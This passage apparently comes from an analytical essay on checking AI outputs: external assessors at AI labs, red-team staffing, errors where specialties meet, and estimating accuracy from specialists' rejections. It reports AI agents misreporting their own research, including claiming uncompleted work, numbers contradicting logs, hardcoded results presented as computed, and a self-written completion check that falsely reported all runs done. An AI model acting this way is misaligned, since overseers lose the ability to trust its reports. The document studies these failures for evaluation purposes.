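Talking to employees is one way to find such places. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticises the assessors' "very narrow scopes". She says employees "tell you what you're missing", but only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to them, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen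 its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

Publishing the limits of each assessor's scope also helps. Transluce can request more access as it works, and plans to report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected the conclusions. Apollo Research plans to list the questions it couldn't assess. But somebody still has to compare the assessors' lists and take responsibility for anything missing from all of them. The developer could give that job, and the access it requires, to one assessor with no other assignment.

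Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that one assessor, a team from METR, would have broader access, similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, whose remit includes red teaming, alignment and safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic asks for expertise in assessing advanced models and in how tests of them can go wrong. People with this expertise are well placed to notice gaps, but may need a biologist or a lawyer to judge what they find.

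An assessor with broad access may still examine some topics more thoroughly than others, and a list of the topics covered would not show the difference. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

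Outsiders also can't fully check such work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so specialists from other fields can't check the redacted evidence for things METR missed.

### Specialists and roaming generalists

A red team can also cover overlooked areas by including generalists who test whatever they like. Suppose a system's failures are spread evenly over ten areas, but the developer has thought of only eight. A specialist might find 80% of the failures in one area and none elsewhere, while a generalist might find 10% of the failures in every area, including the two the developer missed.

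| Team | Share of all failures found | Share found in the two unlisted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Eight specialists, one per listed area | 64% | 0% |
| Eight generalists | 57% | 57% |
| Eight specialists and a second specialist in one area | 65.6% | 0% |
| Eight specialists and one generalist | 67.6% | 10% |

If all failures matter equally and people's findings are independent, the first eight places should go to specialists. The ninth should go to a generalist, because a second specialist in the same area would mostly rediscover what the first one found. The generalist is the better choice if they find more than about 4.5% of the failures in each area. If failures in the unlisted areas are much more harmful than the others, perhaps because the developer has built no safeguards there, generalists should get more of the places.

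The example favours generalists by assuming that they recognise the failures they produce, although they may know least about an unlisted area. Generalists therefore need specialists to consult, including some from outside the areas on the developer's list. Specialists could also spend part of their time testing outside their own areas. After OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's view that no single research team can explore every useful idea for a test. That supports using teams with different approaches, though it doesn't show how many of their members should be generalists.

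Two independent teams can also estimate how many failures they have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 distinct failures, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the failures the first team found, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, which suggests 30 failures. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. It works only if every failure has a similar chance of being found, and it doesn't cover areas that neither team searched. The developer should therefore let the second team choose its own areas before showing it the first team's list.

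## When one output crosses many specialties

Gaps like the ones between OpenAI's four assessors can also appear inside a single output. The dangerous combination of drugs in the treatment plan is an example of an interface error, a mistake in how parts of an output that belong to different specialties fit together. The argument that such errors make human oversight unreliable has three premises:

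1. An output is sound only if every part is sound and all the parts fit together.
2. Each specialist can judge only one part.
3. Nobody is responsible for how the parts fit.

If all three are true, every specialist can do their job perfectly and still approve an unsound output. Narrower specialists wouldn't help, because they would check the parts more accurately but still not check whether the parts fit together.

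### Six parts and fifteen pairs

Suppose an output has six parts, each from a different specialty. Each part has a 5% chance of containing an error, and the specialist who checks it catches 80% of these errors, which the project then corrects. Errors are independent. Each part then has a 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% chance of still being wrong, so the probability that all six are correct is 0.99⁶, or about 0.94.

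Six parts make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. If each pair has a 2% chance of an interface error that nobody checks for, all the pairs fit with probability 0.98¹⁵, or about 0.74. The whole output is then sound 70% of the time. If somebody catches half of the interface errors, this rises to 81%.

| Who checks the output | All parts sound | All pairs fit | Whole output sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 74% | 74% | 54% |
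| Six specialists, each checking one part | 94% | 74% | 70% |
| Six specialists who never miss an error in their own part | 100% | 74% | 74% |
| One generalist who catches half of all errors | 86% | 86% | 74% |
| Six specialists, and somebody who catches half of the interface errors | 94% | 86% | 81% |

The generalist does as well as six perfect specialists. This comparison favors the generalist, who may catch far fewer than half of the errors in six unfamiliar subjects. But it shows a drawback of narrowing that doesn't arise when each item belongs to one specialty. When a project splits one person's job between two people, a fit between parts that one person could have checked now spans two people's work.

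The problem grows quickly with the number of parts if any two of them can clash. But in most outputs, many pairs of parts have little to do with each other. In the hospital's report on screening for depression, the cost chapter depends on how many patients will need treatment, but hardly at all on how antidepressants affect bleeding. The table compares outputs in which every pair can clash with outputs in which each part depends only on the one before it. Whether there are six specialists or ten, each checks one part, as before, and nobody checks whether the parts fit together.

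| Parts | Pairs, if all can clash | Whole output sound | Pairs, if only neighbours can clash | Whole output sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 91% | 2 | 93% |
| 6 | 15 | 70% | 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 45 | 36% | 9 | 75% |

Sometimes one part affects all the others, as kidney disease affected drugs for both heart failure and depression in the British guidelines described earlier. A nephrologist who read the whole plan could check how the kidney disease affects each of the other parts. So a project can save a lot of work by finding out which pairs can clash, but it needs people who know about the possible clashes. Counting pairs also leaves out errors that arise only when three parts combine, and six parts make 20 sets of three.

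### Whether specialists can judge one another's parts

The second premise depends on how narrowly people specialise. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers to a field have more to learn before they can add to it. Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that innovators respond by studying longer and narrowing their expertise, which makes them rely more on teamwork. In his data on inventors, specialisation, teamwork and age at first invention all rose over time.

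An AI output that draws on six specialties resembles the work of one of these teams, but evaluators have no co-authors to ask about it. Human co-authors can explain who worked out what, and they have usually questioned some of one another's assumptions before an outside reviewer sees the result. Evaluators of an AI output may have to assemble a team of specialists themselves. But one AI system that knows all six subjects might make fewer interface errors than six people who barely understand each other. The 2% in the example could therefore be too high or too low.

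In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), the philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that specialists are increasingly unable to evaluate each other's work, even within a discipline, according to Crooked Timber's *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I* (2023). As Nguyen explains the argument in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy* (2018), practical arguments now stretch across several fields. The case for a type of nuclear reactor shielding might start with premises from particle physics, draw inferences in chemistry and conclude in nuclear engineering, so nobody controls every step. Fields also have different standards for good arguments, so experts in one field struggle to tell real experts in another from fake ones.

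Millgram adds that every argument has defeaters (facts that would overturn it), and that people stop noticing them when an argument crosses several fields. For instance, a psychiatrist may assume healthy kidneys when choosing a dose, while the nephrologist who knows the patient's kidneys are failing never learns of that assumption.

Nguyen accepts that fields are mutually incomprehensible but thinks outsiders can still find out which ones to trust. Some fields have what he calls a litmus test, a success that anyone can recognise. He can't follow an aeronautical engineer's reasoning, but he trusts the field because planes generally don't fall out of the sky. Trust can then spread from one field to another. Nuclear engineering visibly works and depends on theoretical physics, so its success is some reason to trust theoretical physicists too.

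This helps a project choose its specialists, but it doesn't show that an AI system has combined their fields correctly. That requires a litmus test for the output itself. Someone who can't read code can sometimes see that a program does what they asked for, however many specialties went into it. The treatment plan can also be tested by its results, but only by giving the patient the drugs, which could cause harm if the plan is wrong.

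According to Nguyen, Millgram proposes that philosophers work as translators between fields. In *Are you Serious?*, a later reply to his critics, Millgram denies that experts can provide quality control across disciplines by explaining themselves to non-experts. He suggests a kind of check across areas of expertise that he calls "refractive equilibrium".

But the second premise is too strong. Specialists can judge some of what lies outside their own part of the output if they have time and something to check it against, as the historian who didn't specialise in Lincoln could.

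Even a weak ability to notice interface errors would be useful, because each one lies between two specialists' parts. If each specialist has a 30% chance of noticing the error, independently of the other, at least one will notice it 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time. In the six-part example, that would raise the share of sound outputs from 70% to 81% without hiring anyone else. But each specialist would have to read the parts next to their own, which they can't do if, for example, the project sends the psychiatrist only the psychiatric pages.

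### Rejecting sound work

Specialists can also err in the opposite direction and undervalue work that crosses fields. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (2016), Bromham, Dinnage and Hua analysed 18,476 proposals to an Australian Research Council programme. Proposals that combined more distant fields were less likely to win funding, even after they accounted for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

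One explanation for the lower success rates of interdisciplinary proposals is that reviewers treat them unfairly. Each reviewer may hold the familiar part to the standards of their own field and distrust the rest. Another is that the proposals really are weaker on average, because combining distant fields is difficult and applicants may know less about each of them. A third is that committees divide their work by discipline, so a proposal that spans several has no obvious advocate. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show how good the rejected research would have been.

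Dividing an evaluation among specialists can cause false rejections even if every reviewer is fair. Suppose six specialists each independently fail 5% of the sound parts they read, and one failure is enough to reject the whole output. The project would reject 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, of sound outputs. An AI developer that added specialists to tighten its checks could reject more good work and still miss as many errors where the specialties meet. Asking a second expert to confirm each objection would reduce false rejections.

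### Making someone responsible for the fits

The third premise describes how a project assigns its work, so the project can make it false by assigning the work differently. For example, many hospitals already ask a pharmacist to check all of a patient's drugs in combination, regardless of which doctor prescribed them.

When an output has no equivalent of a pharmacist, each specialist could write down what they assumed about the other parts. The psychiatrist might write that the dose assumes normal kidney function and no other drug that affects bleeding. A coordinator could send the first assumption to the nephrologist and the second to the cardiologist. With six specialists, the coordinator would review six lists instead of searching 15 pairs of chapters for clashes, and would only need to know which specialist to ask about each assumption.

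This method catches only the assumptions that specialists notice they are making. A psychiatrist who has never treated a patient with kidney disease may not think to mention the kidneys. The method also can't catch a clash that nobody knows about yet. The coordinator would reduce interface errors but not eliminate them, and the project would still need to measure how many get through. It could do this by planting errors, such as a dose in one chapter that contradicts a test result in another. Testing specialists only on questions from their own fields would not show how often these errors get through.

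### Combining findings in Kosmos

There is some direct evidence that AI systems are worse at combining findings than at producing them. Kosmos is a research system from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal, and it works for up to 12 hours, executing an average of 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers. Some of its agents analyse data while others search the literature, and they share results through a common store. Kosmos then writes reports that combine the two kinds of finding.

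*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) asked scientists whether each of 102 statements from three of these reports was accurate. The scientists repeated the analysis themselves or searched the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. Overall, 79.4% of the statements were accurate. The counts in the table are the ones that fit the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Statements checked | Accurate | Share |
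|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |

With only 19 synthesis statements, the true share could be from about 36% to 77%. If the statements were independent, a gap this large between synthesis and the other two types would arise by chance about 2% of the time. However, all 102 statements came from three reports, so one bad line of reasoning could have produced several wrong statements.

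Bad fits may not fully explain the low score. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as if they were scientifically valuable, and the evaluators found that it made claims that were too strong. The standard for judging an interpretation is also less definite than the standard for a calculation, so one scientist may reject an interpretation that a colleague would accept. The study doesn't report how often two scientists agreed.

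One of the Kosmos runs contains a clear interface error. The system analysed chemicals from the brains of mice in a cooled state that protects them from injury. Its estimates for the 15 most affected chemicals were nearly identical to those of the original researchers. It then went further and concluded that the brain was recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, instead of making new ones. But the data showed only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and measuring how active a process is requires tracking the chemicals over time. A statistician might find nothing wrong with the calculations, and a neuroscientist might find the conclusion plausible. To see the problem, a reader has to check whether the measurements can support the conclusion.

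Kosmos is also a good test of the first premise. Each discovery in its reports rests on about 25 claims. If each claim is accurate 79.4% of the time and errors are independent, all 25 will be accurate in only 0.3% of discoveries. By that premise, Kosmos almost never produces a sound output. Yet the research groups that worked with it estimated that one full run was equivalent to about six months of their own work. Mitchener and colleagues argue that Kosmos is valuable because it finds true and interesting things, even if it isn't always correct. A scientist can discard the false claims and test the rest.

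The first premise is wrong for outputs that people use for ideas. It is much closer to true for a treatment plan or a bridge design, where people act on the whole output and one bad fit can cause serious harm. Even in research, experts need a lot of time to discard the false claims, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated way to do it reliably.

### AI-written papers and the records behind them

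In October 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions published *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of complete AI research papers. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in subjects such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and set the conditions that each follow-up had to meet. Nine AI agents then attempted all 15. Each agent had to submit a paper with its code and its logs, the automatic records of what the code did.

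An AI judge graded the 135 papers against rubrics that another AI system had drafted and the scientists had edited. The rubrics covered integrity, completeness and whether the research was good enough for the scientist. No paper met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity. The table lists the kinds of integrity failure, with a rough guess at what a reader would need to find each one. Many papers had more than one kind.

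| Integrity failure | Papers | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code or the planned method | 90 | The code and the plan |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 | The logs |
| Claims of work that the agent never completed | 68 | The logs |
| Use of test data during development | 23 | The code or the logs |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Often the paper alone |
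| Misreported results for the method used as a comparison | 15 | The logs |
| Results typed into the code and presented as computed | 2 | The code |

Someone reading only the paper would miss most of these failures, however well they knew the subject. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the judge's notes. One agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 rounds when the logs recorded 320. Another reported ten repetitions of an experiment after running nine.

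Lee and colleagues didn't test how many failures a judge would find from the papers alone. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran such a test in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, using two older AI research systems and an AI auditor. The auditor had to decide whether a piece of research contained a methodological flaw, such as choosing which results to report after seeing how well each experiment did on the test data. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone and 74% of the time with the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from a 2026 paper by Luo and colleagues, and describes the cases as balanced, so guessing would score about 50%.

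A human specialist given only the paper might do better than the AI auditor, but not for every flaw. If an agent runs 20 experiments and writes up only the best one, the paper can look exactly like an honest report of a single experiment. Luo and colleagues also found that both systems sometimes used only part of a dataset, or invented data, without mentioning it in the paper. They advise journals to require the logs and code with any AI-written paper.

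Someone also has to check that the records support what the paper says. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results from the same AI-written papers back to the agents' files, and 53 had no proper support. Only six of the 53 were missing from the files. The other 47 were real numbers attached to the wrong thing, such as a different experiment or measure. One agent reported that its method multiplied a certain kind of quantum operation by 1.57, but that number was the time in seconds that a step had taken.

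These errors resemble interface errors, since the number and the sentence can each look fine until somebody compares them. Searching the files for the reported value would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. An AI model given the sentence and the three closest matches in the files still accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. But catching most of these errors takes patience more than knowledge of several specialties, unlike catching the clash between two drugs. A careful research assistant could probably trace many of the numbers and leave the scientist to judge the science.

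The figure of 114 depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different AI judge regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed six. The original judge was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was also the best of the nine agents. But the second judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also found the fewest problems in the papers by OpenAI's agents.

The results also improved quickly from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, up from six for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 passed on four, up from none for the earlier Claude Opus 5. No paper met every condition, partly because a paper failed if it missed a single criterion. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the scientific quality criteria, four of GPT-6 Astra's papers passed that part.

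These figures allow a rough test of the assumption that errors are independent. Each paper had about 18 integrity criteria, and GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of them on average. If its errors had been independent, about ten of its papers would have met every criterion, close to the actual 11. The same calculation predicts about two papers for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had six, and between two and three for Claude Opus 5.5, which had four. Errors seem to cluster in some papers, leaving others with none. If interface errors cluster in the same way, more outputs will be sound than the six-part example suggests, but the unsound ones will contain more errors on average.

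Checking the records can also go wrong if the check depends on the work it is meant to test. Claude Fable 5 planned to try four types of model at two settings, but it scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that it had finished, but the program took its list of experiments from the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. Anyone who checked the runs against the schedule would also have missed the error, because the schedule itself didn't match the plan.

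Some bad fits don't appear in the records at all. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to read three of the AI-written papers each, without knowing which agents had written them. The AI judge had given one paper good marks on two criteria about earlier research because it included the comparisons. One scientist agreed that the comparisons were there, but complained that the paper didn't explain how the earlier research motivated the new method.

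## Using specialists who can only say what is wrong

The scientists who read those AI-written papers had proposed the research themselves, so they knew what a good answer would look like, but for some questions nobody does. Yin and colleagues doubt that any one person will be able to verify the hardest AI outputs, and propose using what specialists can rule out. For example, a cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. Their other examples are a financial analyst who can tell that a company isn't in their industry and an engineer who can tell that a bug isn't in their part of a program.

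A specialist who says only that one particular answer is wrong gives a complementary label, as opposed to an ordinary label, which identifies the correct answer. With enough complementary labels, a project can estimate how often an AI system is right on a multiple-choice test without an answer key.

### From wrong answers to accuracy

The method works like this:

1. Write K possible answers to each question, exactly one of them right, and find one specialist for each answer.
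2. For each question, draw one of the K specialists at random, with equal chances.
3. Ask that specialist whether their own answer is the right one.
4. Record a "yes" as an ordinary label and a "no" as a complementary label.

Suppose each question has four possible answers, and 1,000 questions have received a "no", each ruling out one of the three wrong answers at random. An AI system that is right 70% of the time answers 700 of them correctly, and on those it never gives the ruled-out answer. On the 300 it gets wrong, it gives the ruled-out answer about a third of the time, or about 100 times. It therefore avoids the ruled-out answer on about 900 questions.

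The project sees only the 900 and has to work backwards. If A is the system's accuracy and q is the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out answer, then

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2) / (K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With K = 4 and q = 0.9, accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Each time the system gives a ruled-out answer, the project counts three mistakes, because for each one it catches it probably misses two. On its own, q overstates accuracy, since even a system that got every question wrong would avoid the ruled-out answer two-thirds of the time. The formula is a special case of a result in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018), which is about training AI systems on such labels.

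The random draw makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true accuracy if the project repeated the exercise many times. Every question has the same 1-in-K chance of going to the specialist whose answer is right, so the questions that receive a "no" are a fair sample of the whole test. Each wrong answer is also equally likely to be the one ruled out, whichever wrong answers the AI system tends to give.

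If the specialists chose which answer to reject, the estimate could be badly wrong. Suppose they always rejected the most tempting wrong answer, and the AI system chose that answer in 60% of its mistakes. The system would give the rejected answer on 18% of questions instead of 10%, and its estimated accuracy would be 46% instead of 70%. If they rejected an obviously silly answer that accounted for only 10% of the system's mistakes, the estimate would be 91%.

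### The price of a weaker label

A complementary label carries less information than an ordinary one, so a project needs more of them. With n labels, the variance of the estimated accuracy is A(1 − A)/n for ordinary labels and (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n for complementary ones. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, a project therefore needs

(1 + (K − 2)/A) × n

complementary labels. The price rises with the number of answers and falls as the AI system gets better.

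| Possible answers | AI system's accuracy | Complementary labels needed per ordinary label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 70% | 3.9 |
| 4 | 30% | 7.7 |
| 16 | 70% | 21 |
| 16 | 20% | 71 |

The last row is discouraging, because a hard task with many specialties is the kind of task the method is for. But the method also produces some ordinary labels, since one specialist in K says "yes". Yin and colleagues combine the two kinds by inverse-variance weighting, which makes an estimate from each kind of label and gives more weight to the more precise one. The weight on the ordinary estimate is

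w = (variance of complementary estimate) / (sum of both variances).

Suppose a project with four possible answers asks 400 questions and gets 100 yeses and 300 noes, and the AI system is right 70% of the time. The variances are 0.0021 for the ordinary labels and 0.0027 for the complementary ones, so w is about 0.56. If the estimate is 72% from the ordinary labels and 68% from the complementary ones, the combined estimate is 70.25%. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the ordinary labels alone. In practice the project has to calculate the variances from its own estimates, which can introduce a small bias that shrinks as the number of labels grows. Yin and colleagues also derive a maximum-likelihood version, which gave almost the same results in their experiments.

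### Cheaper questions for the same specialists

If the specialists are as dependable as the method assumes, a project can get more information from them. It can ask specialists about the same question, in random order, until one says "yes" or only one answer remains. With four possible answers, this takes 2.25 specialists on average and produces an ordinary label. Alternatively, it can ask only the specialist for the answer the AI system chose. If the system chose heart disease, the cardiologist's "yes" or "no" shows whether the system was right.

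| Method | Specialists asked per ordinary label, or its equivalent: 4 answers, AI 70% right | 16 answers, AI 20% right |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist at random, yeses and noes combined | 2.25 | 13.2 |
| Specialists in turn until the answer is known | 2.25 | 8.4 |
| Only the specialist for the AI system's answer | 1 | 1 |

Compared with asking in turn, the random draw never saves as much as half a specialist per ordinary label, even if the AI system is nearly perfect. Its practical advantage is that each question goes to one person once, with no need to wait for a reply before deciding whom to ask next.

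Asking only about the AI system's answer is by far the cheapest way to score one system, but a new system that gives different answers needs new judgements. Labels from the other two methods can be reused for any number of systems. Specialists who know they are always judging the AI system's answer may also agree with it too readily.

Hospitals already produce a kind of complementary label whenever one department decides that a patient belongs in another. But someone had a reason to send the patient to the first department, so it is closer to the "most tempting wrong answer" than to one picked at random. A project that used these rejections in the formula would probably underestimate an AI system that makes the same mistakes as the referring doctors.

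### Experiments with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists in their experiments. They generated both kinds of label from tests with known answers, because real judgements on tasks beyond any expert would have been too expensive to collect. The simulated specialists never made a mistake, so the experiments can confirm that the arithmetic works but can't show whether real specialists would give good enough labels.

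On standard tests, Yin and colleagues compared each estimate with the AI system's accuracy on the full answer key. They used 300 ordinary labels per test, or 120 for the smaller GPQA. For the combined estimates, they added K − 1 complementary labels for each ordinary one. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard errors.

| Test | Possible answers | Accuracy on full key | Ordinary labels | Same number of complementary labels | Combined |
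|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA-USMLE (medicine) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 5 | 83.9% | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 |

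The complementary estimates were roughly two to three times as uncertain as the ordinary ones, as the formula predicts. Combining the labels reduced the standard error on all five tests. The combined estimate was closer to the full key than the ordinary one on three of them, but on GPQA it was more than five points too high. An error of that size is not surprising with so few labels.

Two other tests were meant to resemble real specialties. One came from *EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025), which collected annual reports by Japanese companies. The task is to identify a company's industry from its report, and each of 16 industries stands for one kind of analyst. The original set has 496 reports, which gives about 31 ordinary labels and 465 complementary ones. The AI system's accuracy, estimated from the complementary labels alone, was 10.8% with a standard error of 16.5 points,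 so the estimate could hardly distinguish a useless system from a mediocre one. Adding the complementary labels to the ordinary ones reduced the standard error only from 7.1 to 6.5 points. By the cost formula, the 465 complementary labels were worth about as much as seven ordinary ones.

Yin and colleagues then extended the set to 3,269 reports. The standard error was 2.9 points with ordinary labels alone and 2.6 with both ordinary and complementary labels, so most of the improvement came from having more reports. Complementary labels helped more on medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, where they reduced the standard error from 0.96 to 0.73 points. The AI system was right about 70% of the time on the abstracts, compared with about 20% for the industries. Yin and colleagues used abstracts because they knew of no public medical test whose categories matched medical specialties, but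 sorting research papers is quite different from diagnosing patients.

### Improving agents with the same signal

A score that needs no answer key could also help to build better AI systems. Yin and colleagues tried this with ADAS and AFlow, two programs that search for good agents, which here means series of steps in which a language model works on a problem. The programs generate new agents, score them and build on the best. Scoring normally requires known answers, but they used scores from complementary labels instead, on 120 questions each for mathematics and medical abstracts and 88 for GPQA.

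On all three tests, the resulting agents beat hand-designed agents. For medical abstracts, ADAS produced an agent that lists the main medical principles in the text and then uses the list to choose a category. AFlow's agent writes a review of the abstract, proposes several answers and picks the most consistent one. The comparison with hand-designed agents doesn't show how much the weaker labels hurt the search.

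Yin and colleagues ran each search twice, scoring once by the raw share q and once by the corrected accuracy, and reported the better result.

| Test | ADAS, raw q | ADAS, corrected | AFlow, raw q | AFlow, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2% | 42.4% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 88.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Medical abstracts | 61.6% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

They attribute the differences to the correction, which multiplies the noise in q by K − 1. This can't be the whole explanation, because the correction multiplies real differences between agents by the same amount, so the agent with the highest q still has the highest corrected accuracy. The differences may come from how the search programs respond to the size of a score, or from luck, since each search takes a different path.

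Training directly on complementary labels becomes much harder as the number of answers grows. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) sorted photographs into 100 categories. An AI system trained on uniformly drawn complementary labels reached an accuracy of only about 6%. They raised this to 46% by replacing the uniform draw with an uneven one. They grouped similar photographs, fixed four candidate labels for each group, and had an AI model choose one of the four that didn't fit. The uneven draw makes the labels more useful for training, but the simple accuracy formula no longer works. A project that uses complementary labels for both training and evaluation would therefore need a separate, evenly drawn set for evaluation.

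### When a specialist is wrong

The method depends on specialists being right about the answer in their own field, both when they accept it and when they reject it. Suppose 400 breathless patients each have one of four equally common conditions: heart disease, lung disease, kidney disease or anaemia. A project asks one specialist in each condition to judge 100 patients drawn at random. The AI system is right 70% of the time for every condition, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. The table shows how one overconfident cardiologist changes the estimates.

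| Cardiologist | "Yes" answers from all four | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Claims 30 patients who have something else | 130 | 56% | 70% | 62% |
| Rules out heart disease in 10 patients who have it | 90 | 70% | 64% | 67% |

The middle row shows the result to expect from specialists who pull cases towards their own field, as the physicians in *Medical errors as a result of specialization* did. The AI system diagnosed 21 of those 30 patients correctly, but the project marked it wrong on all 21. If the system had also wrongly diagnosed heart disease in these patients, the cardiologist would have confirmed its mistakes, and the estimate could have been too high.

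In the last row, only ten wrong answers out of 400 lower the complementary estimate by six points. The AI system had correctly diagnosed heart disease in seven of the ten patients, but the formula counts each of those seven diagnoses as three mistakes. With 16 possible answers, it would count each as 15.

Real people do make such errors. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) paid online workers to look at a photograph and four random labels, and pick a label that was wrong. Between 2.8% and 5.2% of the labels they picked were right, depending on the set of photographs. The photographs showed ordinary objects and animals, and with ten categories, random choices would have been mistaken only 10% of the time. If 4% of complementary labels are mistaken and there are ten possible answers, a system that is right 80% of the time will appear to be right only 52% of the time.

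The workers also tended to reject "airplane" and "automobile", and for photographs of vehicles they tended to reject animals. Drawing the specialist at random prevents this bias, because specialists can't choose which answer to judge. It doesn't reduce mistakes, which harmed training more than the workers' preferences in the *CLImage* experiments. Choosing training settings using only complementary labels also lowered accuracy by up to about five points, compared with using the right answers. This could be a problem for agent searches, which make many such choices.

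A project that knew its specialists' error rates could correct for them, much as it can correct an AI system's score for evaluators' mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate how many items with known verdicts this takes for AI judges. In one of their examples, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and about 200 such items are needed to narrow the range of uncertainty to ten percentage points. For questions that no human can answer, there may be no items with known verdicts.

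### Answers that are missing or overlap

For these estimates to be accurate, the list of answers must include the right one for every patient. Suppose that 80 of the 400 patients have a condition not on the list, and the AI system is still right about 70% of the others. Its true accuracy is 56%, because it can't be right about the 80. But all four specialists correctly say "no" to these patients, so none of the 80 gets an ordinary label, and the estimate from ordinary labels is 70%. The estimate from complementary labels is 59%, and the combined estimate is 65%.

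The specialists' fields also must not overlap, or two specialists could both rightly say "yes". *Toward Safer Diagnoses* gives the example of IgG4-related disease, a rare inflammatory condition that can resemble cancer or an autoimmune disorder. Patients often see several specialists and have unnecessary treatment or surgery before anyone identifies it. An oncologist and a rheumatologist might each claim such a patient, or each assume the patient belongs to the other.

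Even the boundaries of official categories are a matter of judgment. Japan's official classification has 33 industries, which Sugiura and colleagues considered too fine and merged into 16. They kept banking separate from other finance, and machinery separate from electronics. They also point out that investors may prefer their own definitions and that companies change industry as their business develops. Merging categories reduces K, so the method needs fewer complementary labels, but each specialist then has to judge a wider field. With all 33 industries and an accuracy of 20%, the project would need 156 complementary labels for each ordinary one.

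Counting the yeses can reveal some of these problems. If exactly one answer is right and the specialists make no mistakes, the share of yeses should be close to 1/K, however hard the questions are. In the example with missing conditions, the project would get about 80 yeses instead of 100, and a shortfall that large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The overconfident cardiologist would stand out even more, with 55 yeses out of 100 questions instead of 25. But a gap in the list can cancel out an overlap, so a normal share of yeses doesn't prove that the list is sound.

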